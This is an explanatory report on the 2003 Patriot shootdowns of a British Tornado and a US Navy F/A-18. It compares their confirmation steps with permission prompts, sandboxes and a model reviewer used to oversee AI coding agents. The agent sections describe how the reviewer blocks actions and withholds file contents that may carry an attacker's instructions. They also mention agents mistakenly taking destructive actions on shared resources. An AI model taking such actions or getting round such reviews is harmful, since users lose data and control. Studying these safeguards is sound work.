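# Friendly fire by automated air defences and the design of confirmation steps for AI agents

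## How automated air defences decide to fire, and how AI agents ask permission

Automated air defence systems detect aircraft and missiles by radar, identify each one by computer, and either fire on it or recommend that their crew do so. AI agents are AI models that use tools to run commands, send messages or change files on somebody's behalf. The two have little in common technically, but both often require a person's approval before an irreversible action based on a machine's judgement. Both therefore raise the question of what that approval adds when the machine has already classified the situation.

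Automated air defences have a longer record than AI agents. They have at times shot down aircraft of their own side, which armed forces call fratricide or friendly fire, and often an operator at the console could have prevented it. Much of the evidence concerns Patriot, a missile system that the US Army introduced in the mid-1980s to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

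### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a power plant, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station, the only part of the battery that is crewed during an air battle. The crew work from screens that, according to MIT Technology Review, show the computers' conclusions as icons. Several batteries answer to a battalion headquarters, which coordinates their control stations, and an Air Force authority above the battalion grants permission to engage. The battery's own radar covers only part of the sky, so the crew must rely on the battalion for much of what they could know about other air traffic. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the headquarters as the battery's closest connection on a battlefield where it can otherwise be very much alone.

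The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides an engagement into stages, from surveillance of the airspace to an assessment of whether the shot worked. The radar first detects something. Software then joins successive detections into a track, which is a hypothesis that they come from one moving object. Interference can produce a track when no object is there.

The system next classifies the track, deciding what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identifies whose side it is on. The Army's definition of classification also includes nationality, but this report treats the two separately because a system can get one right and the other wrong. Both judgements depend on measured features such as speed, height and heading. A trigger is the set of features that makes a system propose or take an action. The system also estimates where and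 when the object will strike, and pairs it with a launcher.

The rules of engagement are the orders that set out when a force may attack. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, a unit may fire only on tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire on anything not positively identified as friendly, including an unknown aircraft. The rules also specify which commander may approve the shot. The decision and the launch follow, but even after launch, an order to hold fire requires the crew to stop the missile in flight if they technically can.

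These steps are not always independent. An aircraft's type does not show whether it is friendly, because friendly and enemy countries may fly the same model. But Army doctrine generally treats a ballistic missile as hostile based on its distinctive flight path alone. This is reasonable, but it means that once the software classifies a track as a ballistic missile, it has in effect identified the track as hostile too. A single classification error can therefore make both checks fail for a friendly aircraft.

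### What silence from an aircraft means

The main instrument for identifying aircraft is IFF (identification friend or foe), which uses coded radio signals. The U.S. Air Force's *AWACS tests new identification system* describes two key components: an interrogator, which sends a question, and a transponder, whose reply marks the aircraft as friendly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists five modes, which can work together or alone. The two that matter for the events of 2003 are Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted.

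A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly transponder may have failed, its crew may have switched it off, or the two ends may hold different codes. How weak depends on the traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand friendly aircraft are flying for every hostile one, that one friendly transponder in a hundred fails to answer, and that hostile aircraft never answer. The thousand friends yield ten silent tracks and the enemy yields one, so a silent track is still ten times likelier to be a friend. In general:

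odds of hostile, given silence = prior odds of hostile × (chance of silence if hostile ÷ chance of silence if friendly)

With these figures, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 1/1,000 × 100, or one to ten. They are a hundred times higher than before it failed to reply, but the aircraft is still probably friendly. A missing reply by itself therefore leaves an aircraft unknown, and Patriot has an "unknown" category separate from "hostile".

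Army doctrine permits commanders to count the lack of a friendly code among the grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile. The UK Ministry of Defence found that Patriot's software in 2003 also treated a missing reply as one of the features of a hostile missile. There is a reason for this, since an attacking missile will not send a friendly reply, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not send one either.

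### Targets that leave little time

A crew with ten minutes to decide could call the battalion or watch what the track does next, but two kinds of missile leave less time than that. One is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. Aircraft usually launch it from outside the defences' range. When it targets the battery's own radar, the crew are firing to save themselves, and their right of self-defence overrides the usual requirement to wait for permission from higher command.

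A ballistic missile burns its engine early in flight and then falls along an arc, arriving at great speed and presenting a small radar target. Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give total flight times for two Iraqi missiles, six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein and three to four for the Al Samoud. The crew have only the time that remains after the radar has found the missile and the software has classified it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with such systems, much of it for the US Army, considers the mechanics of a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in them (*Patriot Wars*, 2017).

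### Confirmation and veto

Patriot has two operating modes, which use the same radar and the same operator. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it, so the engagement goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

Semi-automatic mode requires confirmation, meaning that the system does not fire until a person approves. Automatic mode gives the person a veto, so the system fires unless the person stops it. If the operator is distracted or still thinking when time runs out, a missile gets through in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires.

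According to the MIT slides, not firing could lead to thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If we assume 1,000 deaths in the first case and ten in the second, and that the interceptor works, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the track is a real missile exceeds 10 in 1,010, or about 1 per cent. So it is reasonable to give the operator only a veto when a city is under missile attack. But the calculation depends on that probability, and if the operator's only source for it is the classification on the screen, the operator is not judging the risk independently.

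The same split recurs higher up the chain of command. Under what the U.S. Army calls centralised control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters before it fires. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and intervenes only in exceptional cases. An "engage hold" order leaves the system in automatic mode but stops it from automatically engaging one specified target. In Hawley's view, though, Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, and operators have few ways to influence its logic. That logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to counter a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly airliner.

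Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, in which the machine does the work while a person watches and intervenes when needed. The supervisor learns about the world through the machine. This is largely true of an operator who must authorise each shot as well, because they look at the same icons as one who can only stop it. An operator can therefore confirm a shot without knowing anything the software does not. In Hawley's account of the Patriot decision cycle, the human contributes outside information and context. A crew with such information, for instance a flight schedule, can catch an error when asked for approval, but without it their approval mostly repeats the machine's decision.

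They may also have it and not use it. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. People with this bias miss what the system misses or accept its wrong recommendations. Hawley uses "automation misuse" in nearly the same sense. Trusting a machine that is almost always right about the kind of case at hand is not bias, but it is hard to know which cases those are.

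The word "autonomous" is easy to misread in reports on the 2003 incidents. The UK Ministry of Defence described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "operating autonomously", and FlightGlobal (2004) changed this to a system in "autonomous mode". A reader could easily conclude that the battery fired by itself. In Army usage, autonomous operations begin when a firing unit has lost all communications with higher headquarters, and its commander takes full responsibility for the decision to shoot. The term applies whether a person or a computer initiates the launch. The battery that shot down the Tornado was not completely isolated, since it could still reach headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring unit. Hawley uses "autonomy" differently, to mean machine control in which people cannot intervene.

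### Permission prompts and their alternatives

An AI agent works in a loop. After the user sets a task, the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has unusually detailed public documentation of its controls. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that would edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and asks the user to approve the action. This request is called a permission prompt.

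A prompt shows the user the proposed action and a few possible answers. For example, when the agent first tries to read a file outside the folders it is working in, the user can allow or refuse either that read alone or all such reads. If the user doesn't answer, the agent doesn't take the action, so the prompt is a form of confirmation, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode.

Permission prompts for AI agents share a weakness with automated air defences. By the time a prompt appears, the agent has already decided what it is dealing with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists, among the causes of dangerous actions, an agent honestly mistaking a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. The command shown to the user follows from that mistake and may not reveal it. A user who reads that the agent is asking to delete a database learns what will happen to the database,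 but not who else depends on it. Frequent prompts also cause what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Developers can reduce the number of permission prompts in several ways, the simplest of which is a set of fixed rules. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a named kind of action run without a prompt, and a deny rule blocks it in every mode. Such rules are predictable, but a broad one can permit far more than its author intended. For instance, a rule that lets an agent run any code in a general-purpose programming language lets it do nearly anything the computer can do. A stricter setting refuses every action that would otherwise need a prompt, while a laxer one removes nearly all the checks.

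A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an action can reach once it runs, so safety does not depend on anyone having judged the action correctly beforehand. However, each new capability has to be configured, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

The remaining alternative keeps the approval step but replaces the person with a model reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code's version leaves most file reading, and most edits inside the project, unreviewed. Fixed rules settle some of the remaining actions, and nearly all the others go to the reviewer. In the design that Anthropic described, a quick filter, instructed to err towards blocking, checks each action first. A slower step with written reasoning then re-examines whatever the filter flags. The reviewer receives the user's messages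 and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might carry an attacker's instructions. Without the excluded material, the reviewer cannot always check the basis for an action. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

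When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode, and current versions of Claude Code normally start in it when a person works with the agent in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. It is unrelated to Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person objects. Auto mode is a confirmation step in which a second model, instead of the user, must clear an action sent for review before it runs. If that model returns no verdict, Anthropic's software does not run the action.

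## The British Tornado shot down in March 2003

A US Army Patriot battery shot down ZG710, a two-seat Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A jet, over Kuwait in the first days of the invasion of Iraq. This happened at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, which was 11.48 p.m. GMT on 22 March, so sources use both dates. Several American accounts mistakenly give 24 March. An RAF Board of Inquiry exchanged evidence with parallel US Army investigations, and the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Board's findings in May 2004.

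### From the descent to the launch

Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator, were flying the second of a pair of Tornados back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a bombing mission near Baghdad. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF before engine start and found it working, and on the way home the two men confirmed that its switches were in the right positions. Main then began to descend.

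A Patriot crew in the area were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their screen, and the track was coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide. They launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly.

According to CNAS (2021), a US defence think tank, the system needed human approval for each engagement, and the operator gave it. The approval step was therefore a confirmation rather than a veto.

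Early reports blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the Tornado had failed to re-enter Kuwait through the zone reserved for friendly aircraft. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), who had reported from inside another Patriot unit, recalled that the first news to reach that unit blamed the dead crew, and that press accounts later said they had forgotten to switch on their IFF. But the Board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, and that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, deliberately or by accident.

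### How the contributory factors joined

The Board named eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot battery's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolated operation, and IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF, the routing of aircraft, and the orders and instructions to aircrew. Several of these factors did harm only because another was present. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

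The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures did not set off the warning in the cockpit. The Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had responded to any IFF query during the mission, although a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem. The RAF had procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The Board also considered the instructions for flying without IFF to be misleading.

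*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, analysed the shootdown using engineer Nancy Leveson's method. In Leveson's model, accidents most often happen when whoever controls a process misunderstands it, which can happen even if every component works. The airmen wrongly believed that their aircraft was identifying itself as friendly, and the soldiers wrongly believed that a missile was heading for their radar.

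The battery had little chance of correcting its error. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought this isolation might also have made it harder to obtain the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode. Nobody had loaded those codes, so the battery could query the Tornado only in Mode 4. McCarthy observes that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

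Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have saved the aircraft. A power failure that disabled Mode 4 could have disabled Mode 1 too, and the Board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more probable. Information that did not depend on the Tornado's transponder would have been more useful. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the other Tornado's IFF was working. If the Patriot crew had known that two aircraft were returning together and that one had identified itself as friendly, they would have had good reason to doubt that the other was a missile. The Board thought that a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

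The aircraft's route brought it within the battery's reach. The people who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries stood or where their missiles could fly. An air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, but a land headquarters in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriot units. Liaison staff worked at both headquarters, yet the Board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

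The self-defence rules then allowed the crew to fire without consulting anyone who might have known the target was not a missile. The Cove gives the battery's status as "weapons tight", which limited it to firing at hostile tracks, but the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and therefore as hostile. A stricter status might have made no difference, because a Patriot crew may fire in self-defence even under "weapons hold", which the news agency UPI describes as the strictest.

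The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, an attitude that Army researchers later studied in detail. This crew had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to the weapons Iraq had or to false alarms.

Automated target identification, IFF and the human operator all failed, and they were not very independent of one another, although CNAS describes the result as the simultaneous failure of three independent systems. Patriot's software counted the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, and the Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. When the crew checked the IFF result, they saw the same missing reply that had helped to produce the symbol on their screen. The operator then relied on that symbol. Three independent checks that each fail once in 100 cases would all fail together once in a million,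 but if the second and third merely repeat the first, all three fail together once in 100.

### Narrow evidence and a broad match

A narrow set of evidence triggered the anti-radiation missile symbol. The Ministry of Defence describes that evidence as the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. That description does not cover scheduled return flights, the presence of a second Tornado, or the weapons Iraq had.

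The Army had programmed Patriot with criteria for the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. The criteria were broad because, as McCarthy notes, Patriot units deploy to many countries and must recognise missiles with very different flight characteristics. But the Board thought they should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq".

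Tighter criteria for classifying missiles reduce the number of friendly aircraft that fit them, but give the crew no more information about the aircraft that still do. They might also miss a missile that Iraq had acquired without the planners' knowledge. Extra evidence, such as information from a data link to headquarters, avoids that risk and may let the crew recognise a friendly aircraft even when its flight profile fits a missile, but it has to reach them in time.

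A safeguard that depends on how the software classifies a target cannot correct a wrong classification. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army's later manual requires crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. For anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode and typically use the automatic one. If the software again mistook a friendly jet for an anti-radiation missile, the crew would apply the missile rule, and the manual-mode requirement would not protect the jet.

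### How often an alarm would have been real

Broad criteria were especially dangerous in Iraq because almost everything in the air was friendly. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the war, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. The 60 Patriot batteries deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen at some point.

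Patriot's assigned role in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that Iraq's air force never engaged and that nobody fired anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems. Iraq fired none, but an American jet did fire one. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational testing, told the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that nearly any aircraft over Iraq was by definition "either ours or British". The Patriot crew could not have been certain of this on the third day of air strikes, but coalition aircraft already far outnumbered Iraqi ones in the air.

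The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect. Suppose coalition aircraft make 1,000 flights a day, one in 100 has a silent IFF, and one in 100 of those silent aircraft matches the profile of an anti-radiation missile. The number of false alarms per day is then

1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.1

or two in 20 days. Suppose also that planners expect 0.1 real missiles over the same 20 days, which is roughly a one-in-ten chance of a single missile, and that the system detects every one. Then

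share of alarms that are real = real missiles detected ÷ (real missiles detected + false alarms) = 0.1 ÷ 2.1

which is about 5 per cent. If criteria ten times tighter cut the false alarms to 0.2 and still caught every real missile, the share would rise to 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 33 per cent. Other assumptions give different results:

| Illustrative case, over 20 days | False alarms | Real missiles detected | Share of alarms that are real |
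|---|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Criteria ten times tighter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Ten times tighter, but missing half the real missiles | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Broad criteria, with one aircraft in ten silent | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Even a system that detects every missile can thus be wrong about most of the objects it classifies as missiles. Tighter criteria help a great deal, but even in the best of these cases an alarm is twice as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile, so a crew would still need another way to tell them apart.

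The reliability of IFF matters as much as the criteria do. The Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive described the same weakness. In earlier exercises, too many queries had overloaded aircraft transponders, and the share of aircraft that crews could positively identify remained too low.

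UPI reported that in Green Flag, a 1988 US exercise, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly fighters that strayed into missile zones when IFF and radio were jammed, and 6 per cent when IFF was restored. These rates do not apply directly to Kuwait, because those aircraft had left their assigned zones while ZG710 was following its return procedures. They do suggest how much Patriot crews relied on IFF.

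### What waiting would have cost

The Board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. The aircraft's profile matched a missile's at the start of the descent, but an aircraft on its way to a runway eventually turns or levels out, whereas a missile aimed at the radar would keep coming towards it.

Some simulation evidence suggests that delay helps. UPI described a 1995 workshop paper in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for between 30 and 79 seconds while in range of a Patriot, and hostile aircraft did so for at least 90 seconds. Waiting 60 seconds after acquiring a target cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86 per cent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. This worked because the two ranges did not overlap and because the Patriot could still shoot at a hostile aircraft a minute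 later, which may not be true of an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had only about a minute, so a 60-second wait would have used all of it.

If the missile had been real, waiting too long could have led to the loss of the battery's radar and possibly some of its soldiers. AP reported that the following day an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a US Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. The strike damaged the radar, and the military reported no US casualties. One strike can't establish the usual outcome, but it shows that a battery can lose its radar without losing soldiers.

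The larger danger was to the ground troops that this battery was mainly assigned to defend against missiles. Riggs reported that intelligence officers had warned another Patriot battalion that Iraq might begin by firing missiles carrying weapons of mass destruction.

Shooting down a friendly Tornado kills two people. In the illustrative figures, the broad criteria produce 20 false alarms for every real missile. If every shot hits, firing at every alarm would kill 40 airmen for each missile stopped, and would save lives on average only if that missile would otherwise have killed more than 40 people. The tighter criteria produce two false alarms per missile, which lowers the threshold to four deaths. A commander who feared a chemical attack on undefended troops could reasonably have expected more than 40 deaths. The same policy would be very hard to justify for a battery that stood to lose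 only its radar.

Larry Lewis, an analyst whom Brookings quotes, argues for "tactical patience", which means exposing a machine to more risk while it gathers better information. This suits an uncrewed system best. A Patriot battery has people nearby, though they sit in a shelter separate from the radar, the target of an anti-radiation missile.

The crew's deadline also depended on the classification, because they had to act quickly only if the track was a missile. If it was a Tornado, they could have watched it all the way to the runway. The symbol therefore gave them reason both to fire and not to spend time checking. They could not safely ignore the deadline, but they could have watched for a change of course for part of the minute and still had a chance of firing in time if the track did not turn.

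### One minute or three

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, and The Times gives 60 seconds. The Cove also gives about one minute for the decision, but states that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The longer figure seems to measure a different span, which would include the interceptor's flight and perhaps some time before the crew began their decision or after they made it. The Cove does not give a source for the three minutes, so the official figure of about one minute is safer for the decision itself.

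The Times puts the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery when the missile struck, and calls this one minute's flying time. That would mean 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound and implausible for an aircraft descending to land. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) gives the same 16 miles as the distance to the air base. The minute makes more sense as the time the battery's crew had before a much faster missile would have arrived, although the Ministry of Defence does not explain how the Board reached that figure.

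If the crew had three minutes, they could more easily have sought help by radio through the neighbouring battery. If they had one minute, someone at headquarters would have needed to have the answer ready. In either case, a working data link would have given them the information before the alarm.

### Responsibility and remedies

US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline. The British Board agreed that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules, but considered the rules a contributory factor because they were not robust enough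 to protect a friendly aircraft from misclassification. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, which was only one of the factors the Board listed.

At the inquest in 2006, the coroner Andrew Walker called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticised the battery's placement so close to a busy flight path. His comments are compatible with the finding of no negligence, because soldiers can follow bad rules correctly, and others could have changed the rules, the criteria or the route beforehand.

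Sources disagree more directly about how well the crew was prepared. The coroner considered them inadequately trained, The Times called them inexperienced, and Flight International (2004) described them as newly trained. The Ministry of Defence wrote that they were "fully trained" but that the training had concentrated on the wrong things. If the Ministry was right, more of the same training would not have helped much.

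The Board made 12 recommendations. Those in the published summary include research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and the people running operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure. Either measure could have alerted ZG710's crew that their IFF was not replying. The Board had no power over Patriot's criteria or rules of engagement, so it asked British liaison officers to follow up on how the Americans acted on their own findings.

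The US Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, repairs to Mode 4 and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. The Army briefing said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Given what the Army meant by "autonomous", this more likely referred to isolated batteries like the one that shot down ZG710, although Government Executive presented it as advice against automatic operation.

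Some Patriot procedures changed within days. UPI quoted a British commander telling his crews that the Americans had revised Patriot's rules of engagement and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". According to CNAS, Patriot units also stayed in standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April, ten days after the loss of ZG710, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

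## The US Navy F/A-18 shot down in April 2003

On 2 April 2003, a US Army Patriot battery launched two interceptors that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Commanders had added a safeguard against automatic launches after the loss of the Tornado ten days earlier. An officer unintentionally removed it by giving an order he meant only as preparation.

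### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Defense Science Board counted this as one of three fratricide incidents involving Patriot during the war, although the Patriot was the target in this case.

The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, thought the pilot probably knew that a ground missile radar was tracking the jet, but perhaps not that it was a Patriot. If so, the pilot was right about the type of threat but wrong about whose it was, whereas the crew who shot down the Tornado got both wrong. Coyle believed the pilot had done the right thing. A Patriot had just killed two allied airmen, and a pilot who waited to identify the radar might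 also have been killed.

Other aircrews used less drastic ways to make a Patriot break its radar lock. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history by Lambeth, who reported that "more than a few" had dropped chaff (material that confuses radar), manoeuvred hard and called the AWACS radar planes. Such a call could give the battery information its own screens lacked, but only if the aircrew noticed the lock and had time to call.

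### Launchers on standby

According to Hawley, the system stayed in automatic mode, but with its launchers on standby it could not engage a track until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before any shot.

They had a reason not to rely on semi-automatic mode, which Hawley considers not automated enough for ballistic missiles. Standby seemed to keep the speed of automatic mode while leaving the last step to a person.

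Before the invasion, Riggs watched a Patriot battalion in Kuwait deal with ballistic missile tracks that appeared when nothing was there, and with friendly aircraft that appeared as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice, so the soldiers had to learn to recognise them during live operations.

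A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal U.S. Army information paper, listed among the war's problems that Patriot sites in different countries had not shared information about such anomalies. No one told the pilots about them either. White's father told Riggs that his son's squadron received no warning except the news that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado.

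### From the track to the launch

White was flying with a second F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk shortly after midnight. Near Karbala, the two jets came within range of Patriot batteries protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division on its way to Baghdad. Intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads.

US Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which classified its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile. Its crew concluded that they and the unit they were defending were the target. Riggs, who relied on unnamed sources for these events, identified the second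 battery as Echo Battery, from the battalion he had accompanied. Its screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's position.

At the battalion's command centre, the tactical director, who oversaw the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software had already classified a track as a ballistic missile. Once the launchers were ready, the first one available would fire.

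Press reports of Central Command's summary differ on what the centre ordered. The Washington Post wrote that it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a website's reformatted copy of a news story, quotes the summary as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors were launched. The quoted wording fits Hawley's account better, because an order to change a launcher's status is not necessarily an order to fire. Riggs's sources also said that the order "cocked the gun" and set off an automated launch.

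The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker near the end of its flight. Hawley writes that the seeker had no ballistic missile to find and found White's jet instead. An interceptor fired at a false target should normally hit nothing. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that an interceptor should search only a limited area, yet two of those fired at friendly jets had changed course significantly to reach them. A narrower search might have spared White, but it could also make an interceptor miss a real missile if the battery's prediction of its path was slightly off.

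Navy officials told White's father that the pilot had radioed that he saw the launches, which appeared as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

### An order whose effect depended on the mode

A Patriot launch required both a decision to engage, which automatic mode left to the software, and a launcher that was ready to fire. Standby removed the ready launcher but left the software's decision in force, so the same order had different effects in different circumstances:

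| State of the system when the order arrives | Effect of "Bring your launchers to ready" |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | The launchers become ready, and the system waits for the operator to authorise a shot |
| Automatic mode, no target that the software would engage | The launchers become ready, and the system will fire at the next such target unless the operator stops it |
| Automatic mode, with such a target already on the screen | The system fires unless the operator stops it |

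The tactical director seems to have expected the first result and got the third. In standby, the operator nominally had to confirm a launch rather than veto it, since nothing would launch until a person acted. But officers also used the action that counted as approval to get ready, so the tactical director could approve a launch without knowing that anyone had asked for approval.

The hold was also in the wrong place, because it applied to the launchers. Lifting it approved whatever target the software had selected, whether or not anyone had examined that target. A hold on the decision to fire would have let the launchers be made ready while the system waited for an operator to approve or reject that particular track. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few places to intervene in this way, which may be why commanders put the hold on the launchers.

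The arrangement encouraged this mistake under time pressure. With a missile apparently seconds away, a careful officer would want to finish the slow mechanical steps while checking the track. That is sensible if the preparation can be reversed, but here it left no more time for checking.

Hawley leaves open whether the tactical director did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what this meant in the heat of the moment. Ignorance is plausible, because the Army's information paper described general knowledge of Patriot's initial settings, and of how they affected the air battle, as "minimal". The remedy depends on which it was, since better training would help an officer who had never learned how standby and automatic mode interacted, but one who knew and forgot would need a reminder when giving the order, such as a warning that a launcher would fire as soon as it was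 ready.

Standby gave some protection, because a false track could appear and vanish without causing a launch while the launchers were down. That protection ended once somebody believed a track enough to prepare for it, which was when checking the track again mattered most.

### Two batteries reporting one missile

Central Command found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". How much the match should have raised their confidence depends on whether the second battery would have made the same mistake as the first.

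Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a real missile are 1 to 1,000 before any report, and that a battery always reports a real missile but also raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100 cases without one. As with a missing IFF reply, a report multiplies the odds by how many times likelier it is when the threat is real than when it is not. The first report therefore multiplies them by 100, to 1 to 10. The effect of a second battery's report depends on how often that battery repeats a false alarm from the first.

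If the batteries err independently, the second report multiplies the odds by another 100, making them 10 to 1 in favour of a missile, a probability of about 91 per cent. But if whatever fooled the first battery has a 50 per cent chance of also fooling the second, the second report only doubles the odds, to 1 in favour and 5 against. The probability of a missile is then about 17 per cent.

Two Patriot batteries use the same kind of radar and classify objects in much the same way, so if one misclassifies a flight path, the other may well do the same. The crews' judgments were not independent either. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol on Echo Battery's screen indicated that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile. Agreement between batteries was good evidence that they had detected something, but much weaker evidence that it was a missile.

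Interference would make the reports less independent still. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed a way in which this could happen. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. When two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft, one of them may receive an echo of the other's pulse and time it from the wrong starting point. The resulting error in distance is:

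error = (speed of light × difference in sending times + difference between the radars' distances to the aircraft) ÷ 2

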